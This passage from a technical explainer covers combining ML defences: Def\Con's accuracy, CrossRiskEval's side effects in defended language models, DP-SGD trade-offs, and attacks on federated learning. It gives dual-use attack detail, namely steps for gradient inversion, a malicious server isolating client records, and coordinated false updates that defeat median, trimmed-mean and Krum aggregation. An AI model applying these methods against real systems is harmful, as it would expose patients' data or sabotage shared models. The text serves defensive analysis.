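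### How good are Def\Con's predictions?

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan compared Def\Con with the simple rule on eight pairs of defences that other researchers had tested and 30 that no one had tested. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly.

| | Def\Con | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eight known pairs | 90% | 40% |
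| 30 new pairs | 81% | 36% |
| 30 new pairs, after tuning | 86% | not reported |

Def\Con correctly classified seven of the known pairs and 27 of the new ones. Better settings then resolved a conflict it had failed to predict, which raised its score to 86 percent.

The simple rule is a poor baseline because answering "compatible" every time would score 50 percent, more than the rule scored on either set. The eight known pairs aren't an independent test, because the researchers refined Def\Con on earlier published work. The 30 new pairs are a fairer test, but they contain only seven or eight conflicts, depending on whether one counts the conflict that tuning resolved.

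All eight conflicts that Def\Con identified across both sets involved a watermark that relied on a backdoor and a later defence that weakened the watermark. Def\Con missed both of the lasting conflicts that didn't involve a watermark. In one, a fairness constraint stopped a method of recognising stolen models from working, probably because the constraint moved the decision boundary. The researchers tried 36 combinations of settings on each dataset, and none fixed this.

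The other missed conflict was between adversarial training and pruning, which can remove backdoors from a finished model. After pruning, accuracy under attack fell from 77 to 46 percent on clothing images and from 37 percent to zero on face images. The researchers suspect that pruning overwrote the effects of adversarial training because the parameters holding the backdoor overlap with those that provide robustness. Def\Con missed this because it checks for overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage. Applying the check across stages would catch this conflict but also raise false alarms, since pruning didn't undo a fairness constraint in another test.

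Def\Con can also predict conflicts that don't occur. It wrongly predicted that DP-SGD would erase a watermark made of slightly altered training images. Those images were typical enough for DP-SGD to leave their influence largely intact, so whether the two defences conflicted depended on the type of watermark.

The researchers also tried a few sets of three defences that Def\Con marked as compatible, and report that all of them worked. This overstates how well at least one set worked. When they combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark on the answers, the explanations' error on clothing images was eight times as high as without the other two defences.

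These tests used small classifiers and images of at most 48 by 48 pixels. Only four of the eleven defences could be applied to census data, which left two pairs to test. Both matched the predictions. The researchers adapted their evasion attacks to each defence, but planted every backdoor with the same white square. An attacker who designed a backdoor to survive a particular combination of defences might do better. For language models, *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) measures side effects directly on 32 defended models.

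### Optimising several defences together

The evaluation left out ten pairs in which both defences change the training procedure. Those ten include every pairing of adversarial training, DP-SGD and fairness constraints, the defences the hospitals are most likely to want. Def\Con marks all ten as conflicting because each defence alters the whole model.

A developer can still combine such defences by redesigning them to work together. In joint optimisation, the training program pursues several goals at once. For adversarial training and fairness, the goal could be

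$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big] + \lambda\, G(\theta)$$

The first term is the usual loss under attack, $G$ is the gap in error rates between groups, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that gap. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ narrows the gap but usually reduces accuracy or robustness.

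Adding DP-SGD is harder because the gap $G$ compares averages over whole groups. One patient's record can therefore affect the gradients of others, and clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that patient's influence. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan describe a method by Yaghini and colleagues that estimates fairness on a public dataset, so the estimate uses none of the privacy budget. They also cite proofs that no accurate two-label classifier can be both differentially private and perfectly fair, so joint methods for this pair can at best reach an acceptable compromise.

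Evidence on adversarial training with DP-SGD is mixed. One group found that combining the two made models generalise worse. Others changed the procedure to improve the trade-off, for example by training first on public data.

Joint optimisation takes expertise, and a method built for one pair of defences rarely works for another. Some methods work only for simple models such as logistic regression. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan found that earlier researchers had struggled to combine more than two defences. Explanations and some ownership checks have no training objective to combine, so developers would have to modify them first.

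### Measuring instead of predicting

Developers can now run many of these tests with existing software. Amulet, the library by Waheed and colleagues, includes standard attacks and measures for eight risks, along with defences against most of them.

Waheed and colleagues used it to test outlier removal against model theft, a pair with no shared factor in the guideline. After they removed 40 percent of the census records, the model's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 77.6 percent, but a stolen copy still matched its predictions on 99 percent of inputs.

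Waheed and colleagues also tested how adversarial training affects model theft. The only factor the two share is capacity, which suggests that the defence makes theft harder, but earlier research had found that it makes theft easier. In the new tests, the effect depended on the data. As adversarial training on clothing images was strengthened, the stolen copy's agreement with the original rose steadily from 92 to 96 percent. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 84 to 79 percent and then rose to 87. They conclude that developers have to measure such effects on their own models.

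Amulet's evasion attack, PGD, uses gradients, so to test a model trained with DP-SGD, the hospitals would have to add an attack that doesn't.

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) present a framework that runs combinations of defences, one defence after another, and measures the result. They tested about 700 combinations and found that the outcome depends on the stage at which each defence acts and on the order of defences within a stage. They surveyed 35 published defences but brought only 11 into the framework. Some research code doesn't reproduce its published results, and some can't pass its output to the next step. For example, a program that only reports a score for a dataset doesn't supply the cleaned data that a training program needs.

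Amulet can't yet test two defences that both change the training procedure. To find out whether DP-SGD and adversarial training work together on their X-rays, the hospitals would have to write the combined training program themselves.

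## Do defences of large language models also raise other risks?

Defences of language models often raise other risks, but the effects vary so much between models that a result for one may not hold for another. The broadest evidence comes from *One Risk Down, Another Up*, a paper by researchers at Shandong and Tsinghua universities, first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026. It uses a test procedure called CrossRiskEval to compare 32 defended models with the same models before the defence.

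### What CrossRiskEval measures

The procedure has nine risk scores, and a higher score always means more risk.

- **Safety:** how toxic the model's answers are, how often it goes along with harmful instructions (misuse), and how often it refuses harmless ones.
- **Fairness:** how often it fails to recognise a stereotype, agrees with one, or answers a question built on one.
- **Privacy:** how far its judgements about privacy differ from people's, how often it goes along with a direct request for private information, and how often an extraction attack gets it to reveal a real email address from the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages.

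For a controlled comparison, the researchers applied six defences to each of three models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Two of the defences target safety. DPO, a form of alignment training, makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and Safe Unlearning trains the model to lose harmful knowledge. To improve fairness, Unbias unlearns stereotypes and task vectors subtract a parameter change associated with bias. The other two defences, NPO and RMU, unlearn private information.

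The other 14 models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, came from the developers of various defences. Some developers used alignment training or unlearning, some edited the parts of a model that carry stereotypes, and one team used DP-SGD.

Each defended model has six scores for risks that its defence doesn't target. The researchers ran every test five times on the model before and after the defence, with the same prompts and matching random seeds. They used a paired t-test to check whether the difference in scores was larger than the random variation in the models' answers.

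### Why relative change can mislead

The scores have different scales, so the researchers report each change relative to the starting risk:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{risk after} - \text{risk before}}{\max(\text{risk before},\ 0.001)}$$

Relative change exaggerates differences that start near zero. After DPO, the share of stereotype questions that Gemma 2 2B answered rose from 0.21 to 0.42 percent, apparently from one answer to two across all five runs, which is a relative change of 100 percent. NPO changed behaviour far more when it raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with stereotypes from 41.5 to 43.5 percent, but the relative change was only 4.8 percent.

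The researchers therefore left a comparison out of their totals if the starting risk was at most 5 percent and the change was smaller than 5 percentage points. They report leaving out 11 controlled comparisons, but their published scores show at least 13 that meet this rule. In one sentence, they also misprint the number of remaining comparisons for the released models as 73 instead of 69. These errors barely affect the overall pattern.

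### More rises than falls

Of the 166 remaining comparisons, 77.1 percent showed a statistically significant change in risk. In the controlled set, risk rose in 42 comparisons and fell in 37. Among the released models, it rose in 41 and fell in 8.

If no defence had any side effects, about eight of the 166 tests would still come out significant by chance, so chance can't explain these results. But a significant change can be small. RMU raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with stereotypes from 41.5 to 42.4 percent, which counts as a rise just as a doubling would. The researchers also ran the test five times but trained each defended model in the controlled set only once, so another training run might give different side effects.

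The table breaks down the significant changes in the controlled set.

| Defence targets | Other risk | Rises | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |

Fairness defences nearly always made privacy worse, while privacy defences had mixed effects on fairness. Many of the rises in privacy risk concern the model's judgements about privacy, which don't reveal anyone's data. But successful data extraction also rose in four of the six controlled tests of fairness defences. In one of these, Unbias raised Gemma 2 2B's extraction score by 11 percentage points, but this rise needs more runs to confirm because the original model's score had a standard deviation of 26 points between runs.

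The effects of safety defences on privacy split evenly overall but differed by method. DPO produced seven of the nine falls, and Safe Unlearning produced six of the seven rises. A method's effect can also reverse between models. With DPO, the score for disagreement with people's privacy judgements rose by 28.3 percent on Llama 3.2 1B but fell by 8.9 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 percent on Gemma 2 2B. NPO reduced agreement with stereotypes by 23.0 percent on Llama 3.2 1B but increased it on the other two models.

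Simple tests can miss a defence's side effects. A released version of Mistral 7B with Safe Unlearning refused every direct request for private information, as the original had, but the share of correct email addresses in the extraction attack rose from 33.8 to 54.1 percent. If the ten hospitals trained the model that summarises their referral letters to be safer or fairer, they would need to repeat the extraction tests afterwards, not just ask it for patient details.

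All the scores are automated. Several come from a classifier that only checks whether the model refused, so a model that answers a loaded question by rejecting the stereotype could still count as failing.

### Do the defences cause these changes?

Any further training can alter a model's behaviour, so the rises in risk might have little to do with the defences. To check this, the researchers took four of these cases and trained the original models on school mathematics problems instead, with the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size. In two cases this lowered the risk that the defence had raised. In the other two it raised the risk by 10 and 20 percent, compared with 36 and 56 percent for the defences. Ordinary training may therefore explain part of the effect, but not all of it.

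The researchers then looked for a cause inside the models. They studied neurons, the individual units in a model's intermediate layers, in seven cases.

1. For each risk, they chose a word that signals a risky answer, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful instruction, and found the neurons that most affected its probability.
2. They kept the neurons that mattered both for the risk the defence targets and for the other risk.
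3. They pushed each neuron's activity up and down. If more activity lowered one risk and raised the other, they called the neuron conflict-entangled.

Each case had between 30 and 185 such neurons. In the five cases where the other risk had risen, the researchers reset these neurons in the defended model to their activity in the original model. This reversed between 21.5 and 94.8 percent of the rise in the risky word's probability. Resetting the same number of similar neurons from the same layers reversed at most 3.5 percent. The defences therefore seem to act partly through these neurons, although the probability of a single word is a narrow measure of risk.

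### Conflict-Aware Freezing

Based on these results, the researchers proposed a remedy called Conflict-Aware Freezing. The developer keeps the parameters leading into and out of the conflict-entangled neurons at their original values, and trains the rest of the model until the defence meets its usual target. The table shows the score for the risk that had risen.

| Model and defence | Other risk | Original | Defended | Defended, with freezing | Rise offset |
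|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Unbias | Privacy judgements | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Unbias | Privacy judgements | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Unbias | Privacy judgements | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | Recognising stereotypes | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |

Freezing helped in all five cases and slightly improved general knowledge scores compared with the unfrozen defences. The 196 percent means the risk ended up below its original level, and the 100 percent refers to a rise of less than one percentage point.

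The method finds neurons for one pair of risks at a time, so a developer has to know which side effect to prevent. The researchers report no scores for the remaining risks, so freezing the neurons may have made some of those risks worse. None of the five cases involved extraction, the privacy risk that matters most to the hospitals' patients. An earlier method, in *The Tug of War Within* (2024), also eased the conflict between fairness and privacy by suppressing neurons linked to both.

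### Adding one defence after another

Developers often add a defence to a model that already has one. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Several of them also worked on CrossRiskEval, so this isn't independent confirmation. They measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid:

$$\text{share undone} = \frac{\text{risk after both} - \text{risk after the first}}{\text{risk before} - \text{risk after the first}}$$

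On Llama 3.2 1B, DPO reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded to 46.7 percent. Adding NPO to protect privacy raised the share to 51.0 percent, which undid 23 percent of DPO's reduction.

In 57 of 144 ordered pairs of defences, the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the first defence. This happened in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with a fairness defence, compared with 18 pairs that began with a safety defence and 9 that began with a privacy defence. The count includes trivial losses, such as one of 0.04 percent of the first defence's benefit. Each result comes from a single training run.

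When applied after a fairness defence, adversarial training undid 19 to 72 percent of that defence's benefit, for both fairness methods on all six models. This version of adversarial training alters the numbers that represent words inside the model. The result fits evidence from image classifiers, where adversarial training made accuracy more unequal between classes.

The order in which defences are applied also matters. On Llama 3.2 1B, adding RMU after DPO undid 31 percent of the safety benefit, but adding DPO after RMU slightly strengthened the privacy protection.

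Meng and colleagues reduced such conflicts by penalising the second round of training whenever it worked against the changes in the model's internal representations that supported the first defence. In six conflicts, this prevented the loss of earlier protection and kept at least 97 percent of the second defence's benefit. The penalty relies on examples from the same benchmarks used to test the method, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar data.

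### Differential privacy, false statements and stereotypes

CrossRiskEval includes only one model trained with DP-SGD, a Llama 2 model adapted to legal texts with a privacy budget of 8. It complied with 85.1 percent of harmful instructions, compared with 72.8 percent for the same model adapted without DP-SGD. It also answered 72.0 percent of questions built on stereotypes, compared with 53.7 percent without DP-SGD.

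Independent research has found that differentially private training can also increase hallucination, a side effect that CrossRiskEval doesn't measure. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on some of the same topics. The table shows the percentage of the model's claims that an automated check found correct.

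| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| None on these articles | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| DP-SGD, budget of 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| DP-SGD, budget of 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private training removed most of what the model would otherwise have gained, and the model made false claims where it lacked information instead of omitting those details. Human reviewers who checked 30 topics from the AI set also found more unsupported claims when the model was trained with DP-SGD. VaultGemma, which was trained privately from the start, got 39.5 percent of its claims about science right, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B.

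Ramesh and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. When they also trained GPT-2 on invented facts with a privacy budget of 13 or less, it learned none of them, not even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. If the hospitals used DP-SGD to train a model that summarises referral letters, it might protect patients' records but get their medical histories wrong.

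The effect on stereotypes is less clear. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, measured how often models gave the stereotyped sentence in a pair a higher probability than the other sentence. On one set of pairs, VaultGemma did so 58.0 percent of the time and Gemma 3 1B 63.0 percent, where 50 percent would mean no preference. When the models wrote text freely, neither was consistently fairer. Tests with multiple-choice questions and tables of personal data were largely uninformative because the models scored barely above chance.

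This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for the Llama 2 model, since preferring a sentence and answering a loaded question are different behaviours. DP-SGD may weaken the model's learning of both true facts and stereotypes. If so, a lower stereotype score would indicate that the model had learned less, and wouldn't guarantee that it treats patients fairly.

### Larger models and filters

The CrossRiskEval models are far smaller than today's leading commercial models, and there is much less evidence about large ones. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after its developer's alignment training. When asked directly, the model endorsed links between "black" and negative ideas 49.6 percent of the time before alignment and 8.1 percent after. When it had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it paired "black"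 with the negative word 64.1 percent of the time before alignment and 91.4 percent after.

As in the Mistral case, direct questions did not reveal the problem. But Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model mostly interpreted "black" and "white" as colours in this task. When they instead used names that suggest a person's race, the rate of biased pairings fell to 38.5 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that alignment changes how a model interprets ambiguous words than that it makes the model treat Black people worse.

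Alignment training may still have wider side effects. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on people's general preferences raised stereotypical bias by 150 percent and privacy leakage by 12 percent on average, and lowered truthfulness by 25 percent.

CrossRiskEval leaves out separate filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. These filters don't change the model's parameters, so they avoid the internal conflicts described above, but they can leak their own training data. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested a filter trained to spot users in emotional distress. Their attack identified 19 percent of the training conversations labelled as showing distress, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Ambiguous conversations were the most exposed. Removing conversations with particular content didn't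 solve the problem, but adding noise to the filter's output reduced the leak.

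## How is distributed training attacked and defended?

In distributed training, computers with different owners train one model together, as the ten hospitals do through federated learning. The server may try to recover patients' scans from the hospitals' updates, and a hospital may send false updates.

### A round of training

Federated learning repeats the following round many times.

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to the hospitals.
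2. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans, for one step or several.
3. Hospital $i$ sends back its update $\Delta_i$, the change in the parameters, along with the number $n_i$ of scans it used.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and adds the result to the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\sum_i n_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A hospital with 30,000 of the 100,000 scans has 30 percent of the influence. The server can't inspect the scans, so a dishonest hospital can gain influence by overstating how many scans it has.

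Ten hospitals can all join every round of training, but phones are less reliable. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes training a keyboard model on perhaps 10,000 of 10 million phones at a time. Some of the selected phones lose power or connection before they finish.

### Rebuilding data from an update

Some updates reveal data almost directly. A keyboard model usually has parameters that change only when the user types a particular word. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that an update therefore shows which words the user typed.

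A fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input, can reveal even more. For a single record, the gradient of a neuron's weights is the input multiplied by some number, and the gradient of its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) is that same number. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore gives the input. If the weight gradients are 0.10 and 0.06 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input values are 0.5 and 0.3. With several records in the batch, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them.

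Most image models are more complicated, so the attacker has to guess. The server knows the parameters and can calculate the gradient that any guessed scan would produce. In gradient inversion, it starts from random noise and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one it received, $g$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; d\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the mismatch and $R$ penalises guesses that don't look like natural images. The attacker can often first work out the label $y$ from the update.

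Early demonstrations of gradient inversion have affected real projects. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patients' information, and the providers did not extend the project.

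Valadi and colleagues then tested how well the attack works on modern image models. They assumed an honest-but-curious server, which runs the training as agreed but studies everything it receives. They also helped the attacker by using one image per update and revealing its label. Of five modern classifiers tested at normal resolution, the attack recovered a partly recognisable image only from Swin-T. With two images per update, that reconstruction became almost entirely noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors when they were trained in the usual way. The researchers conclude that reconstruction is unlikely in modern, well-tuned image systems.

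In several of the resistant models, a random change to the guess often reduced the mismatch more than a step towards the true image did, so reducing the mismatch did not lead the search to that image. Small design choices also affected whether the attack worked. It succeeded on a version of the ResNet-18 classifier that normalises its signals before each filtering step, but not on one that normalises them afterwards.

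This is only limited reassurance for the hospitals, because the tests used one target image per setting and excluded attackers with an image generator trained on similar data. Valadi and colleagues also warn that medical projects often use small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, also found that this kind of attack performs poorly in practice, and they recommend large batches and several local training steps. They support the advice on batch size with a proof that an upper limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size. An upper limit doesn't guarantee a large error, so their experiments, which show the same trend, are better evidence.

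### When the server changes the model

A malicious server can send out parameters designed to make the updates reveal more about the training data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this attack on networks whose first layer is fully connected.

1. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds only to records whose weighted sum is above its own threshold.
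2. The client computes the gradient on all its records and returns it.
3. The server rescales the gradients of two neurons with neighbouring thresholds and subtracts one from the other. Only records between the two thresholds contribute to the difference.
4. If one record lies there, the division described above recovers it exactly. If there are more, the server places new thresholds between them in the next round.

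The server can also check whether it has isolated a single record. Between rounds, it randomly changes the last layer's weights, which rescales each record's contribution by a different factor. This changes the direction of two records' combined contribution, but not that of a single record's.

Against a client with 2,048 records from an income survey, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds, with no false ones. The best earlier attack took 20 rounds, even with information that a real attacker wouldn't have. After four rounds, about 430 of the earlier attack's reconstructions were wrong, and the attacker couldn't tell which. In a table, nobody can tell by looking at a row of numbers whether it describes a real person.

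The two studies don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions.

| | Valadi and colleagues | Diana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Server | follows the agreed procedure | sends specially chosen parameters |
| Model | modern image networks | small fully connected network |
| Records per update | 1 | 2,048 |
| Method | search for a matching guess | exact calculation |
| Recovered | part of one image, from one of five classifiers | every record |

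The server's behaviour matters most. If the server can choose the parameters, it can separate the records in a large batch, so large batches no longer offer much protection.

Clients can look for such tampering before they send anything. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) had each client look for improbable patterns in the weights and compare its losses and gradients under the new model with those under the previous one. In the paper's tests, these checks caught all four attacks every time, but in one set-up with ten clients they raised a false alarm in 34 percent of honest rounds. More cautious settings reduced this to 4 percent and still caught nearly every attack.

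*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) goes further and argues that basic monitoring is often enough. Neither study covers the 2026 attack, which assumes that clients don't check the model. A client that checked would probably notice 1,000 neurons with identical weights, but an attacker who knew about the check might be able to disguise them.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing any single update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. For hospital $i$, with masks $m_{ij}$, the server receives

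$$y_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji} \pmod{R}$$

where "mod $R$" means that the count starts again from zero on reaching $R$. Take three hospitals with updates of 2, 5 and 4, and let $R$ be 100. The first and second share the mask 30, the first and third 12, and the second and third 45.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | +30 +12 | 44 |
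| Second | 5 | −30 +45 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | −12 −45 | 47 |

The numbers 44, 20 and 47 each look random on their own. The server adds them to get 111, which wraps round at 100 to give 11, the sum of the true updates.

If the third hospital loses its connection before sending its update, its masks no longer cancel. Every participant therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the others, who can rebuild the secrets if enough of them remain. But a server could pretend that a hospital had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask the hospital's update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second, personal mask to each update. The others will help remove a participant's paired masks or its personal mask, but never both.

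With 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, the original method requires each participant to send 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *DisAgg*, a 2026 paper on more efficient protocols, notes that the server's workload in this method grows with the square of the number of participants. It also describes a later version in which each participant shares masks with only a few others, so the workload grows much more slowly.

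Secure aggregation doesn't protect the sum itself. If the server controls nine of ten participants, it can subtract their updates from the sum and recover the tenth participant's update.

The sum can also expose data to the other participants. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, show how one participant can recover the others' training sentences. The attacker calculates the average gradient from the change in the shared model and subtracts its own part. It then guesses sentences, checks which ones fit the remaining gradient, subtracts their gradients too and searches again. In one test, four other participants had trained on 128 short sentences. The first pass recovered 51 exactly, and further passes brought the total to 100. An earlier attack on combined gradients, *SOMP* (2026), recovered none exactly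 in their comparison.

The attack uses only information that every participant receives, so secure aggregation wouldn't stop it. However, it works fully only on language models with a particular internal design, and on longer texts it recovered fewer sentences and its checks were less reliable. Clipping had no effect, but adding noise to the shared gradient prevented exact recovery at every noise level tested.

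### Who adds the noise?

Noise can also provide differential privacy for the sum. The amount required depends on who adds it. If the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of $s$, and $n$ participants add equal amounts of independent noise, each participant's noise needs a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt{n}$, because the standard deviation of the total grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

| Who adds noise | Whom participants must trust | Noise in the sum, 10 participants | Noise in the sum, 10,000 participants |
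|---|---|---|---|
| The server, once | the server | $s$ | $s$ |
| Each participant, enough to protect itself | nobody else | $3.2s$ | $100s$ |
| Each participant, a small share, with secure aggregation | most other participants | $s$ | $s$ |

The middle option gives the best protection against a dishonest server, but *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes it as impractical for protecting all of a user's data across many devices. Google once used it to find new words that people type. According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, the privacy budget was 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. With that budget, a device's data could change the probability of any given upload by a factor of up to about 22,000 each day.

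The hospitals also have to decide whether the noise should hide each hospital's whole contribution or each patient's data. Hiding a whole hospital's contribution would take noise comparable to that contribution, and with only ten hospitals this would obscure much of the sum. They would do better to protect individual patients by running DP-SGD inside each hospital.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) proposes adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that training still moves in roughly the right direction. In the paper's tests, which included chest X-rays, this balanced accuracy and protection against reconstruction better than earlier defences. But the noise depends on the private gradient, so the usual calculation of a privacy budget doesn't apply.

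### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones, is the best-documented system in use. In February 2022, Google released a model for predicting the next word in Spanish, its first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) gives its budget as $\rho = 0.81$, on a scale that converts to the usual one by

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

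With a $\delta$ of one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ is about 9.4. The formal guarantee is loose, but it covers everything a user contributes, not just one sentence.

By 2023, Google had trained more than twenty such models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report privacy budgets between 0.2 and 2 on the same scale, or about 4.5 to 15.6 after conversion. Google also used secure aggregation for only two of these models, so for the others, users had to trust Google not to look at their updates on the server.

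Google has since redesigned the system so that phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. The server can decrypt the data only inside secure hardware, which hides its memory even from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. Google publishes the permitted programs, so outsiders can check how they add noise. The new system also controls when each person's data enter the training, which was difficult before because phones were available unpredictably. Daly and colleagues report better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets than the earlier system.

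The data now leave the phone, which the original form of federated learning was meant to avoid. Users have to trust the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that its current versions have known security limitations.

### False updates

A malicious participant can send any numbers it likes. Suppose five hospitals send updates for one parameter, four honest ones of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and a false one of −20. The average is −3.2, so a single attacker has reversed the direction of the update.

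Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a minority. Three rules are common.

- **Coordinate-wise median:** for each parameter separately, the server takes the middle value. Here that is 1.0.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter, the server drops the highest and lowest few values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97.
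- **Krum:** the server picks the one whole update that lies closest to its neighbours.

To apply Krum with $n$ participants, of whom up to $f$ may be malicious, the server gives each update a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

The set $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score. If one of five hospitals is an attacker, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and an update of −20 scores about 878, so Krum selects 1.0.

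### How robust rules fail

Attackers can do better with small, coordinated changes. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, called Little is Enough. The attackers train honestly and measure how much their updates vary. They then all send the same update, shifted from the average by a modest multiple of that variation.

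Suppose seven honest hospitals send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.1. Three attackers each send −0.2, which is within the honest range. The table compares this with the earlier example. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end in the earlier example and three at each end here.

| Rule | One false update of −20 | Three false updates of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 1.0 | 0.1 |
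| Average | −3.2 | 0.01 |
| Median | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Krum | 1.0 | −0.2 or −0.1 (a tie) |

All three robust rules now move the parameter the wrong way, and the plain average does better than any of them. The attackers can repeat this in every round, and an outlier filter will not detect it.

Krum has another weakness in large models because it adds up differences across all parameters. If two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 10. An attacker who stays near the average on all the other parameters can change one parameter by several units, hundreds of times the normal difference, and the update will still be as close to the others as an honest hospital's. Li and colleagues describe attacks that calculate the most harmful update Krum will still accept. They also describe attackers who behave honestly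 to earn a good reputation, attack, and then behave honestly again.

Robust rules also work less well when participants have very different data. Suppose seven hospitals treat adults and three treat children, and one parameter matters only for children's scans. For that parameter, the seven send an update of 0 and the three send 1. The average is 0.3, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0. These rules ignore the three honest children's hospitals exactly as they would three attackers who sent 1. The rules also need to compare individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

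### Training over untrusted computers

Some developers train language models on computers that volunteers or paid strangers provide over the internet. The training text is usually public, so these developers worry less about someone recovering it from updates than about participants who skip the work and send plausible numbers to collect payment, sabotage the model, or copy its parameters.

Robust aggregation may not help when a model is too large for one machine. Each participant may then hold only a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the next participant. A faulty or malicious machine corrupts everything computed after it, and there may be no other results to compare with its own.

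On the other hand, the developer supplies the data and can repeat any piece of work to check it, which the hospitals' server can't do with private scans. If the developer rechecks a random 5 percent of tasks, a participant who fakes 100 of them has a 0.6 percent chance of going undetected. But one who fakes a single task has a 95 percent chance, so spot checks deter cheating for payment better than they prevent sabotage. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a saboteur can hide small changes among them.

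In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used untrusted machines to help train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. These machines only generated answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scored answers. Each machine also sent a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations, which other machines could check much faster than they could regenerate the answer.

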